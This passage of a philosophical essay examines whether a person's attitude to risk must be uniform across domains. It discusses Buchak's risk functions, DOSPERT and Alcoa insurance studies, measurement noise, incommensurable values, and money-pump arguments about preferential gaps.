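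But a person with one risk function sometimes has to look ahead too. Take Allais's second choice, with r(p) = p² and the same values as before, and suppose the draw takes place in two stages. With probability 0.89 the woman gets 1 million. Otherwise she chooses between 1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. Beforehand, she prefers the plan to take the certain million, which is worth 1, to the plan to gamble, which is worth 0.9901. If she reaches the choice, however, the gamble is worth about 1.65 and the million is still worth 1. She then abandons her plan, although she had foreseen everything that happened.

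Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish three ways of handling such situations. A myopic person does whatever looks best at each moment. A sophisticated person predicts what she will do later and plans around it. A resolute person makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it. Only the myopic person fails to carry out her own plans, and few decision theorists recommend being myopic.

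So Buchak cannot condemn having two risk functions merely because a myopic person who has them will lose money. A myopic person with one cautious risk function can lose money too, and Buchak defends having that function by assuming that the person is sophisticated or resolute instead. A person with two functions can use the same defence.

### A dominated choice in a single decision

A better argument for uniformity needs no sequence of trades. Suppose the commuter has a single choice between the cash ticket and the travel ticket, with a 10-dollar charge for the travel ticket. The cash ticket gives her 100 or 0 and is worth 40 to her. The travel ticket, after the charge, gives her 90 or −10 and is worth 50. She picks the travel ticket, although by her own valuation the cash ticket is 10 dollars better whether the coin lands heads or tails.

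This violates state-wise dominance, the second of Buchak's axioms and the principle behind the playground paints example. Anyone with a single risk function that rises with probability satisfies the axiom, but someone with two functions will violate it whenever a prize in one domain is exactly as good as a prize in the other and the losing outcomes are also equally good.

Dominance therefore gives much of the answer Armendt was looking for, but only where the domains differ in the kind of good at stake. It does not settle his own example, because no prize in the gamble for 10 units is as good as a billion or as bad as torture, so there are no equivalent prizes to match. A person's caution could grow gradually with the stakes without her ever choosing an option that was worse in every state.

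Buchak's rule about matching steps excludes that pattern. Suppose a person has r(½) = 0.5 when the outcomes are close together and 0.4 when they are far apart. For her, an extra unit on the better side makes up for losing a full unit on the worse side in small bets, but only two thirds of a unit in large ones. The rule forbids this because the outcomes have the same order in both bets. But someone who thinks high stakes call for more caution will see no reason to accept the rule, and she can reject it without giving up dominance. The case for a single risk tolerance across stakes is therefore much weaker than the case for one across kinds of good.

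### Must a person want to be steady?

Johanna Thoma thinks that arguments about sure losses prove less than their defenders suppose. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) examines the money pump, a series of trades that exploits cyclic preferences to produce a sure loss. Philosophers usually present it as an argument about taking the best means to one's ends, and identify a person's ends with her preferences among complete outcomes. Thoma argues that the money pump argument fails on that assumption, and that it seems convincing because people judge the victim by a more basic desire, such as the desire for more money.

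If we judge the victim by her basic desires, she has gone wrong, but she can avoid this without giving up her cyclic preferences. She could refuse to act on them at the crucial moment or change them temporarily. Thoma concludes that the standard requirements bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. Other people may let their dispositions vary, provided they do not needlessly lose things they want.

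Thoma challenges the rules against cyclic preferences and the central axiom of expected utility, but the same reasoning applies to the commuter. She could sell the cash ticket for 41 and then decline to buy the travel ticket, or treat travel cautiously while the dealer was in the room. If she does not mind being unpredictable, the dealer's trades give her no reason to adopt a single risk function.

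A person who is always cautious with money and always bold about travel behaves predictably over time. She seems unstable only to someone who expects her to have the same attitude to risk in both domains, and whether she should is the question in dispute. The desire for stability would count against her only when she has to trade money against travel, because the same purchase can then fall under either attitude.

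Her single choice between the tickets is harder to excuse in this way. She wants both money and travel, and the option she picks gives her less of what she wants in every state. On Thoma's view, people can be rational without a uniform risk tolerance if they avoid such losses some other way, but the commuter hasn't avoided this one.

### Wanting a chance for its own sake

She might answer that she got something for her 10 dollars. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, object to Buchak's risk function because it makes attitudes to risk wholly different in kind from desires. They think an attitude to risk is a desire about how chances are distributed. In their framework, a person's utility function covers chances as well as outcomes. She can value a half chance of something at more than half the value of having it, or at less, just as she can value a second slice of cake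 at less than the first.

On this account, a person can reasonably have different attitudes to risk in different domains. Stefánsson and Bradley do not require people to value chances of every good alike, and a person has no more reason to do so than to like all foods equally. If the commuter values a half chance of travel at 60 and a half chance of cash at 40, the dealer has charged her for a chance that she wants more. This is like saying that one death is worse than another, except that the comparison is between chances instead of outcomes.

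Bradley and Stefánsson's main example comes from the economist Peter Diamond. An official must give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie, who have equal claims to it. She doesn't care which of them has it, yet she would rather toss a coin than pick one. If only the outcomes counted, she would be violating state-wise dominance, because heads and tails both lead to results she considers exactly as good as picking. Her preference makes sense if she cares about giving each man a chance. If a half chance is worth 0.6 as much to each of them as the good itself, the toss provides a total value of 1.2 and picking provides 1.

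This shows that state-wise dominance is safe only if the descriptions of the outcomes include everything that matters. It also shows what kind of reason can make chances matter in themselves. The official can explain that she values the toss because it is fair to both men, and that she would not toss the coin again after Bobbie had won because Robbie has already had his chance. The commuter has to give a comparable reason why an hour of possibly going on holiday is worth more to her than an hour of possibly having the money to pay for one.

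Perhaps she can cite a difference, because people enjoy looking forward to a trip. By the earlier test for cited differences, if she is paying for anticipation, she should pay for it wherever it arises, and she should not pay for a ticket in a travel lottery when the draw is immediate. If her only reason is that travel is a different domain, the framework of Stefánsson and Bradley allows her preference but does not make it sensible.

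### A model with several attitudes

Until recently, nobody had fully worked out what a person's preferences would look like if her attitude to risk varied by domain and she could still compare every gamble with every other. *Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu 2026) provides a model. In its example, a man values a holiday in Rome at $3,000, one in New York at $2,950 and one in Barcelona at $2,800. He is neutral about risks to money, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900 to him. Yet he would rather have an even chance of Rome or Barcelona than go to New York for certain, because he likes risk more when the prizes are cities.

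The model sorts all prizes into domains. Within each domain Dᵢ, the man applies a function φᵢ to the utility of each prize, takes the average, and converts the result back to the common scale. He then averages across domains, weighting each by its probability:

V = Σᵢ P(Dᵢ) · φᵢ⁻¹( Σₓ qᵢ(x)·φᵢ(u(x)) ),

where qᵢ(x) is the probability of prize x given that the prize comes from domain Dᵢ. Here φᵢ does the work that Buchak gives to the risk function, although it bends the values and leaves the probabilities alone. Let 2,800 dollars be worth 0 and 3,000 be worth 1, so that New York is worth 0.75. For money, φ(t) = t, and the even chance is worth 0.5. For cities, φ(t) = t⁴, and the even chance of Rome or Barcelona is worth the fourth root of ½, or about 0.84. That is equivalent to about 2,968 dollars.

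Dillenberger and Lu show that a person's preferences fit the model, leaving aside some borderline cases, exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

1. He can compare any two gambles, and his preferences are transitive.
2. If one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.
3. Within a single domain, he satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility, so mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses his preference between them.
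4. The same holds across domains, as long as the mixing changes only the probability of each domain and leaves the risks inside it as they were.
5. If he replaces each part of a mixture with an equally good gamble from the other domain, the mixture is worth the same. This prevents his attitude from depending on which domain holds the better prize.

The economists can infer the domains from the man's choices rather than decide on them in advance. In the example, he treats holidays in the Alps and the Rockies just as he treats money, so those prizes share a domain, and only cities fall outside it.

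The first axiom bears on Buchak's reply to Armendt. The man in Dillenberger and Lu's example compares every gamble with every other, yet his attitudes to risk differ between domains, so comparability does not require a person to have a single attitude.

A person whose risk tolerance differs between money and holidays can violate state-wise dominance. Suppose a dealer offers him a choice of two coin flips. One pays 3,020 dollars on heads and 2,820 on tails, and the other gives him a holiday in Rome on heads and Barcelona on tails. The cash flip is worth 2,920 dollars to him and the holiday flip about 2,968, so he takes the holiday flip. But he would rather have 3,020 dollars than Rome, and 2,820 dollars than Barcelona, so he prefers the cash flip's outcome however the coin lands. If the dealer then buys the holiday from him at his own valuation, he ends up 20 dollars poorer than if he had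 taken the cash flip.

The model has another awkward result. It values a gamble between prizes from different domains at the plain average of their worth, so an even chance of Rome or 2,800 dollars is worth 2,900 dollars to him. He regards Barcelona and 2,800 dollars as equally good, yet replacing the money with Barcelona lowers the worth of the gamble by about 68 dollars. He might reply that the fun lies in not knowing which city he will visit. But then the surprise is part of the outcome, and expected utility can accommodate it by counting a surprise trip to Rome as better than a planned one.

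Dillenberger and Lu offer their model to describe behaviour, since several studies have found that people's measured caution differs between settings. They do not argue that the man it describes is rational. Other economists assume a single attitude to risk across domains. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that even within expected utility one can separate how much extra money matters to a person from her attitude to "pure risk". According to Dillenberger and Lu, Alaoui and Penta treat that attitude as the same in every domain.

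Even the model of several attitudes would not help the commuter defend treating the road and the reactor differently. Each domain in that model is a set of outcomes, and each outcome belongs to only one domain. If she thinks that dying in a crash and dying in a reactor accident are the same outcome, they fall in the same domain, and she must value equal chances of them equally. If she thinks that one death is worse, or doubts the engineers' figure for the reactor, that explains the different treatment without a second attitude to risk. Domain-specific caution can matter only between hazards that threaten different things, such as her savings and her life.

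## Does different behaviour show different attitudes to risk?

In the example of the person who keeps her savings in one volatile share but refuses a useful operation, we were told her attitudes to risk. A critic has to infer a real person's attitudes from what that person does or says they would do.

### What people say they would do

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) introduced the questionnaire now known as DOSPERT (Domain-Specific Risk-Taking) in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*. It lists risky activities in five domains: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Examples include putting 10 per cent of a year's income into a very speculative stock, never wearing a seatbelt, bungee jumping, cheating on an exam and disagreeing with one's father on a major issue. People rate from 1 to 5 how likely they are to do each one, and can also rate how risky it seems and how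 much they expect to gain from it.

Researchers scored 116 students in each of five domains and called a student risk-averse or risk-seeking in a domain if her score was far enough from the group's average. In each domain, about one in seven students fell into each category. No student was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four were risk-seeking in all five. The researchers concluded that risk-taking depends strongly on the domain.

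Their counts also show that the pattern in the opening example was rare. Only two students were risk-seeking in one domain and risk-averse in another, while forty-one were in the middle group in every domain. The labels are relative to the other students, so they don't show how cautious anyone was in absolute terms.

Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, later shortened the questionnaire from 40 activities to 30. They found about seven times as much variation among one person's answers as between different people. Much of the variation in one person's answers could come from the activities themselves, since most people would sooner argue with their father than cheat on an exam, however they feel about risk. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against a single attitude than it first appears.

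To separate attitudes from perceptions, Weber and her colleagues fitted an equation to each student's ratings in each domain:

likelihood of doing it = a·(expected benefit) + b·(perceived risk) + c.

If b is negative, then for a given benefit, the riskier a student thinks an activity is, the less likely she is to do it. By this measure, 99 of the 116 students disliked risk in at least one domain and were attracted to it in none. Another 14 showed no clear effect of perceived risk in any domain. So a student who jumps off bridges and avoids the stock market may dislike risk in both cases, but think the jump is safer or more rewarding than other people do. The same explanation fits the finding that men reported more risk-taking than women in every domain except social life. Men expected less danger and more benefit, but gave perceived risk about the same weight as women did.

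The sign of b was usually the same across domains, but this is weaker than a uniform attitude to risk because the size of b varied. On average, b was −0.28 for money and −0.10 for health and safety, and students who strongly disliked perceived risk in one domain were no more likely than others to strongly dislike it in another. Each estimate also came from only ten activities, so the researchers may have missed some students' dislike of risk in some domains.

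The ratings may also partly reflect what people want to do. Students who rated an activity as more beneficial tended to rate it as less risky (a correlation of −0.46), although in most real settings larger risks tend to come with larger benefits. Weber and colleagues suggest that a general liking for an activity may influence both judgments. If so, a smoker may rate the danger as low because she smokes, rather than the other way round.

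### What people buy

Answers to a questionnaire have no financial consequences, so economists prefer to look at purchases. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues studied 12,752 American employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa, which introduced new benefits in 2004. The employees chose how much health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance to buy, and how much of their 401(k) retirement savings to put in low-risk funds. Within each of these six domains, the options differed almost only in how much money the employee stood to gain or lose. Dread, blame and consent therefore cannot explain why someone was cautious in one domain and bold in another.

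The researchers ranked employees by caution in each domain and calculated the correlations between the rankings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The average correlation was between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the method. The correlation between the two kinds of disability insurance was about 0.6 or higher, but the correlation between the retirement account and any kind of insurance was at most 0.07.

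Einav and colleagues argue that the insurance figures, though they look low, are quite high. An employee's other choices predicted her choice of any one kind of insurance at least four times as well as her age, sex, race, pay, family and job did. Even the same employees' choices of health insurance in 2003 and 2004, before and after the company redesigned the plans, had a correlation of only 0.20. Between 2004 and 2005, when the plans stayed the same, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.9. The researchers attribute this to inertia, so keeping the same policy for years may reveal little about a person's attitude to risk.

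They then asked how many employees' choices could reflect a single attitude to risk. For each choice, they worked out the range of caution that would make it the best option under expected utility, and counted an employee as consistent if her six ranges overlapped. Only about 5 per cent were consistent (the paper's text has 5.3 per cent and its table 8). When they allowed an adjustment for each domain that was the same for every employee, the share rose to about 30 per cent. Adjusting only the retirement account raised it to 28 per cent.

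The adjustments can represent mistaken beliefs that employees share. For health, drug and disability insurance they were between 0.42 and 0.55, as if employees expected only about half the costs that the claims records implied. But the adjustments could also represent a real difference in caution between domains that everyone shares, and the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. The 30 per cent also includes about 5 per cent who chose the safest option every time, and their choices can always be made to fit.

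The other 70 per cent may still have been consistent. Suppose 100 employees differ in caution, but each has the same attitude to risk in every domain. Dental insurance is so cheap that everyone buys it except the least cautious employee. Disability insurance is so expensive that only the most cautious employee buys it. The correlation between the two choices is then about 0.01, although everyone is consistent. Buying one policy can also affect how much risk a consistent person wants to bear elsewhere.

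For these reasons, Einav and colleagues think it may be impossible to test reliably whether people are completely consistent. Any such test also relies on assumptions about what each employee knew about her health, what she expected to claim and how she valued money. If employees appear inconsistent, the reason may be that one of these assumptions is wrong. The problem is smaller when the domains are similar. Dillenberger and Lu cite research by Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, who found that households were more cautious when choosing deductibles for home insurance than for car insurance. This is better evidence of a real difference in attitudes to risk, but it still depends on estimates of how likely each household thought a claim was.

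### A general trait and several specific ones

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To study whether abilities are general or specific, psychologists use a statistical model that separates the part of people's scores that all the tests share, called the general factor of intelligence, from parts that only some of them share. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to risk-taking in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, reports of habits such as smoking, and games and lotteries, most of them for real money.

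A general factor did appear, but it accounted for about 19 per cent of the total variation in scores, which is 61 per cent of the 31 per cent that the model explained. It was also stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85 between the first and second scores of the 109 participants who repeated the measures.

The general factor was almost absent from the games and lotteries. Their average correlation was 0.06 with the questionnaires and 0.08 with each other. This is a problem for the view that choices with real money show a person's true attitude to risk, because two such tasks would usually rank the same people very differently.

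Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020), in *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, gave the 30-item DOSPERT to 3,123 American adults and found that a single factor fitted the answers badly. Their preferred model explained 44 per cent of the variation. A general factor accounted for 38 per cent of the explained variation and six domain factors for the rest, so most of it was specific to a domain.

The general part can still be useful for prediction. In *Beyond money*, Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022) gave the DOSPERT questionnaire to 304 adults in North Carolina, who then chose 120 times between a sure payment and a gamble, with one choice paid out at the end. Adding a general factor to a model of the questionnaire answers greatly improved its fit, although the fit remained poor. The general factor also predicted caution about the gambles better than the factor for investing did, so a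 financial adviser might learn something from a client's answers about risks outside finance, such as skiing.

General risk preference did less well in a study of everyday behaviour. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they took various real risks. General risk preference predicted their answers on its own, but added little once the researchers included impulsivity and sensation seeking. Preferences about health and social risks still improved the prediction. Someone who smokes more than her stated attitude to risk would suggest may have trouble stopping, which is a different fault from having inconsistent attitudes to risk.

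### How much of the difference is noise?

The largest recent study suggests that many measures of risk preference are too unreliable to support a charge of inconsistency against one person. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error. It was 0.61 for questions about attitudes, 0.60 for reports of how often people do risky things, and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries. Among the reports, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for risky behaviour in the ethical domain.

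Random error limits the correlation we can expect between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two tasks that each have a reliability of 0.25, the limit is √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25, even if each person's attitude to risk is exactly the same in both. Error does not fully explain the gap between questionnaires and tasks, which remained when Frey and colleagues corrected for it in the 2017 study. Still, a critic learns very little about someone's attitude to risk from seeing her take one gamble and refuse another.

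Random variation in people's answers can also look like a systematic difference in caution. Economists often measure caution either by asking people to choose between a gamble and a sure sum, or by asking what sum they would value as much as the gamble. The two methods often give different results. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) allows for random variation in the answers and finds no tendency for choosing to make people more cautious, contrary to the usual view. Choosing produced more caution in roughly half of the groups of questions, and valuing produced more in the rest. A person whose answers differ between the two methods may therefore have the same preferences throughout.

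Estimates of the VSL vary even more. Elvik reports that estimates from stated choices, in which people say what they would pay for a small cut in risk, differ by a factor of more than 44,000. Differences in wealth and in the type of hazard could explain some of this spread, but hardly all of it, so much of it must come from how researchers asked the questions and how well people understood them. If one survey finds a high price for reactor safety and another finds a low price for road safety, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone values the two differently.

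This doesn't excuse the 190-fold gap that Graham and Vaupel found between workplace and road safety programmes, which does not depend on survey answers.

### One choice, several explanations

Even a perfectly reliable measurement of behaviour would leave the problem that Wolff raised about purchases, because the same action can come from many combinations of belief and desire. Suppose the commuter would pay 20 dollars, and no more, to avoid a reactor risk that engineers put at one micromort. Her neighbour would pay 10 dollars, because he trusts the engineers, values his life at 10 million dollars for small risks and weights outcomes by their probabilities. Any of these differences would explain why she pays twice as much:

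| What differs | Her view | Price of avoiding the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The chance of death is 2 in 1,000,000 | 2/1,000,000 × 10 million = 20 dollars |
| Value | A death from the reactor is twice as bad | 1/1,000,000 × 20 million = 20 dollars |
| Attitude to risk | Her risk function is r(p) = p² | About 2/1,000,000 × 10 million = 20 dollars |

The last row follows from Buchak's formula. If the chance of surviving is 1 − p, a person with r(p) = p² gives death a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², which is very close to 2p when p is small. A mixture of explanations would also fit, since the commuter would pay about 20 dollars if she thought the chance of death was 1.4 times as high as the engineers say and the death 1.4 times as bad.

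Her choices about driving can narrow this down. If she has a single risk function and it explains what she pays for reactor safety, she should also pay about 20 dollars to avoid a micromort from driving. If she pays only 10, her attitude to risk doesn't explain the difference, which must come from what she believes about the reactor or how she feels about that kind of death. Watching her buy more reactor safety wouldn't show which, because thinking the death twice as likely would raise her price as much as thinking it twice as bad. But the neighbour could ask her how likely she thinks it is.

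### What the neighbour needs to know

Before the neighbour calls the commuter inconsistent, he needs to know what she believed about each hazard when she chose, including whether she had heard the engineers' figure and trusted it. He also needs to know what each option offered her and what else she could have done. If she has no bus to take to work, he can infer little from her driving about how much risk she would accept if she had one. Finally, he needs to know whether she made a choice at all, since she may drive out of habit, like an Alcoa employee who keeps last year's insurance.

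The neighbour also needs more than one decision on each side, since a single choice may be a slip. If she repeatedly makes trades like her 50-dollar and 5-dollar ones, and agrees that the chances are equal and that only money and the chance of dying matter to her, the charge holds, because her own account rules out the other explanations.

Governments are easier to examine than individuals, because officials often have to publish how many deaths they expect a measure to prevent and the monetary value they place on preventing each one. A critic then does not have to guess what the officials were thinking.

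## What if the goods at stake cannot be measured on one scale?

Anyone who works out a person's price for safety from her choices assumes that she has one, but she may not. Suppose the commuter can keep her office job or become a mountain guide, which she has wanted to do since childhood. Guiding would add 1 in 1,000 to her yearly chance of dying. She knows the risks, the pay and what each life would be like, and after months of thought she still prefers neither. Then her employer offers her a rise of 100 dollars a year. The rise makes the office job better in her eyes, but she still does not prefer it to guiding.

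This suggests that the two jobs were not equally good to her before the rise. If they had been, the extra 100 dollars would have made her prefer the job that offered it. Two goods are incommensurable when there is no exact rate of exchange between them, so that neither is better and they are not equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument. For the commuter, it runs as follows:

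1. The office job is neither better nor worse than guiding.
2. The office job with the rise is better than the office job without it.
3. The office job with the rise is not better than guiding.
4. So the office job and guiding are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher Joseph Raz used the argument in 1986 to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Decision theorists had discussed a similar argument about preferences since the 1950s.

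Small improvements can also distinguish indifference from what Thornley and other philosophers call a preferential gap. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) imagines someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. She is indifferent, so adding a bill to either pot would make her prefer that pot. Now she chooses between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she prefers neither, and adding a dollar bill to the egg changes nothing, she has a preferential gap. A single choice would not reveal the difference, since she has to take something in both cases.

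Expected utility theory does not allow gaps in the ranking of options, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Buchak's first axiom also rules them out.

A sceptic can deny the first or third premise by arguing that one job may be better for the commuter even though she has not worked out which. That is surely true of some hard choices. It is harder to believe of all of them, because there would then always be an exact salary, to the cent, at which the office job becomes better than the one in the mountains.

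### On a par, or only vague?

Many philosophers conclude from the argument that the options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, thinks that this conclusion is too quick, because the options may be "on a par", a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equally good. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they do not seem exactly equal. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart is comparable with the hopeless sculptor, because he is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that one small step along the line cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so, working back up the line, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo.

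Chang admits that this resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. That puzzle depends on "heap" being vague, and Broome thinks vagueness explains the hard comparisons too. On his view, "better" can be made precise in many ways. Some rank guiding above the office job and others rank it below, and nothing makes any one of them correct.

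Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), gives up part of his older case for this view. That case relied on the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample. For holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and France may be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and so definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large.

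Broome now puts more weight on a puzzle about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France who had to choose between looking after his mother and escaping to join the Free French Forces. Suppose the student can make a fairly safe crossing to Britain on Monday but chooses to stay. On Tuesday only a more dangerous crossing is available, and he takes it. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he has made a more dangerous crossing than he needed to.

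Broome thinks that the student may have done nothing wrong if the options are truly incommensurable, but must have done something wrong if "better" is only vague. On any precise version of the word, either the safe crossing was better than staying or staying was at least as good. In the first case, he was wrong to stay on Monday. In the second, staying was also better than the dangerous crossing, so he was wrong to take it on Tuesday. Either way, one of his choices was definitely wrong, although there may be no answer to which.

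Chang (2022), in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that vague questions behave differently from hard choices. We can settle whether a borderline bald man is bald by simply deciding to call him bald, but arbitrarily declaring that investment banking is a better career than interior design settles nothing. Chang also denies that the student's kind of loss has to be a mistake. A woman who turns down a banking career for design, and later takes the banking career without its yearly bonus, has changed the direction of her life at a cost. Chang thinks hard choices exist partly to allow such changes.

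Her point about baldness is the weaker of the two. Deciding to call a man bald settles how we will use the word, but people can also disagree about that when something depends on it, such as who qualifies for a treatment. Her point about changing direction matters more for risk because it concerns a series of choices. The dispute makes little difference to a single choice, because on either view nobody can show that the commuter would be wrong to take the guiding job or to refuse it.

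### A range of acceptable prices

A person with gaps in their preferences has a range of acceptable prices for risk instead of one price. Suppose the commuter would certainly pay 4 dollars to avoid a micromort, would certainly refuse to pay 60, and has no settled preference in between. The commuter's preferences are then consistent with any VSL from 4 million to 60 million dollars.

For simplicity, suppose guiding is worth exactly 20,000 dollars a year more to her than the office job, apart from the danger. The danger is 1,000 micromorts a year, which costs her 4,000 dollars at the bottom of her range and 60,000 at the top. Guiding is then 16,000 dollars better than the office at the lowest price and 40,000 worse at the highest. If the office paid 100 dollars more, guiding would be 15,900 better or 40,100 worse, so she would still have no preference. A pay rise of 16,000 at the office would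 settle the choice in favour of the office, and a rise of 40,000 for guiding would settle it in favour of guiding.

This calculation uses the rule that she prefers one option to another when it is at least as good at every price in her range and better at some. Each comparison must use the same price for both options. The philosopher Joshua Gert suggested instead that each thing has its own range of values and is better than another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that this rule breaks basic principles of comparison. The ranges for guiding and for guiding with an extra 100 dollars overlap almost completely, so by Gert's rule the better-paid job would not be better.

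If any price from 4 to 60 dollars per micromort is acceptable, the commuter can pay 50 dollars to be rid of a reactor micromort and accept 5 dollars to take on a road micromort. Each choice is acceptable by itself, even if she thinks the two deaths are equally bad.

Hansson reaches a similar conclusion in another passage that Curry published. He uses the term "fallacy of pricing" for the step from "we have to weigh the risks of X against its benefits" to "we must put a price on the risks of X". He says he does not know whether he would prefer 8,000 dollars or a better mark in mathematics for his child. Similarly, he argues, what people will pay to save a life depends on the circumstances, so a general price is a poor guide to particular decisions and makes a moral dilemma look like a problem that arithmetic can solve.

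Hansson is right that the conclusion does not follow, because the commuter can weigh danger against money without having an exact price. But he goes too far in dismissing general prices. A parent who is unsure about 8,000 dollars may be sure about 8 dollars or 8 million, and a range that excludes extreme prices is still enough to decide many cases, as Graham and Vaupel found when they compared programmes.

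Ranges also weaken the argument that every decision reveals a price. If the minister who chose lower running costs over three lives has a range of values for a life, her decision shows only that the lower end of that range is no higher than 100,000 per life. Her next decision could imply a price of 2 million without contradicting the first.

### Trading down

The main objection to gaps is that they seem to let a person lose money for nothing. Suppose the commuter has the office job with the rise. She swaps it for guiding, then swaps guiding for the office job without the rise. Each swap is permissible because she prefers neither option to the other. She ends up back in the office job earning 100 dollars a year less, so gaps can create a money pump without cyclic preferences.

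Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that nothing forces her to make these trades. She could just as reasonably stay a guide, so nobody could rely on the scheme to make money. But he thinks that a person who makes both trades has made a mistake somewhere. It cannot be the second trade, because by then the office job with the rise is gone. Letting it influence her would be like finishing a bad meal because she has paid for it. Only the options she still has should matter, and she does not prefer guiding to the office job without the rise.

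So Gustafsson thinks the first trade is the mistake. He holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person does later, so the first trade must be a mistake even if she never makes the second. His general rule is that she should not give something up for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and offers nothing she prefers to it.

This rule would protect her from the simple scheme, but Gustafsson shows that someone can use it against her. Suppose she has the office job at its usual pay, and a recruiter makes her up to four offers, all of which she knows in advance.

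| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office job, 100 dollars poorer | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Office job, 200 dollars poorer | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Guiding | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Guiding, 100 dollars poorer | Office job at its usual pay |

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she might choose either way because she has no preference between guiding for 100 dollars less and the office job. At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave her with a worse version of guiding and cannot get her anything she prefers to guiding, so by the rule she accepts. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between guiding and the office job at a cost of 200 dollars, and again she might choose either way. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her 200 dollars instead of 100 and cannot get her anything she prefers. So she pays 100 dollars to keep a job that she could have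 kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

Few people will ever meet such a recruiter, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because being rational should not depend on the luck of never facing an awkward situation. He requires only that people have a way to rank two options if they come to compare them, not that they already have an opinion about every possible pair, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having stored the answer.

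### Refusing what is worse than something given up

Thornley proposes that people with gaps can defend themselves by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. The commuter can swap the office job with the rise for guiding, but she must then refuse the office job without the rise.

The same policy works against the four offers. If she refuses the first three, she has turned down guiding at full pay, so at offer 4 she will not take it for 100 dollars less and will keep the office job at its usual pay. At offer 2, having refused to pay 100 dollars, she will not pay 200. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to guiding or to the office job at its usual pay, and neither is worse to her than paying 100 dollars, so she has no reason to pay.

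Thornley also argues that the policy never makes a person act against her preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and she knows what choices she will face. Suppose she passed up A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. This would make her act against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and someone who looked ahead would not have passed up A.

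The dispute is about whether she may let a past option guide her choice. Gustafsson's comparison with sunk costs is persuasive when considering the past leads someone to choose an option she likes less. Thornley's policy never does this. It picks between options when her preferences do not settle the choice, as a coin toss would, with the advantage of preventing a loss.

Gustafsson replies to people who rely on a tie-breaking rule that his argument assumes nothing about what they expect to do, so even certainty about the future would not make the first trade rational. This is hard to accept, because if the commuter knows that she will refuse the office job without the rise, giving up the office job just gets her the guiding job, which she was free to choose. His case against gaps is therefore inconclusive, although it shows that a person with gaps needs to keep track of her choices.

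Thornley was responding to a common claim in writing about AI safety that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility because any other system would lose things it values. His policy would let an AI system with gaps in its preferences avoid those losses too.

The policy also limits how the commuter can use her range. Once she has accepted 5 dollars to take on a road micromort, paying 50 to remove a reactor micromort would leave her 45 dollars poorer than she was before both trades, with the same total risk. That is worse than the position she gave up when she took the 5 dollars, so she must refuse. She could still pay up to 5 dollars. Either trade was acceptable at the start, but making one rules out the other.

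### Policies in the same budget

Even people who reject Thornley's policy have a reason to avoid such combinations when the choices belong together. Chang's defence of changing direction applies to a person who leaves one career for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome (2000) accepts that a person may end up worse off if she disowns her earlier decision, and finds her puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once. A government that funds one safety programme and rejects another in the same budget endorses both at once.

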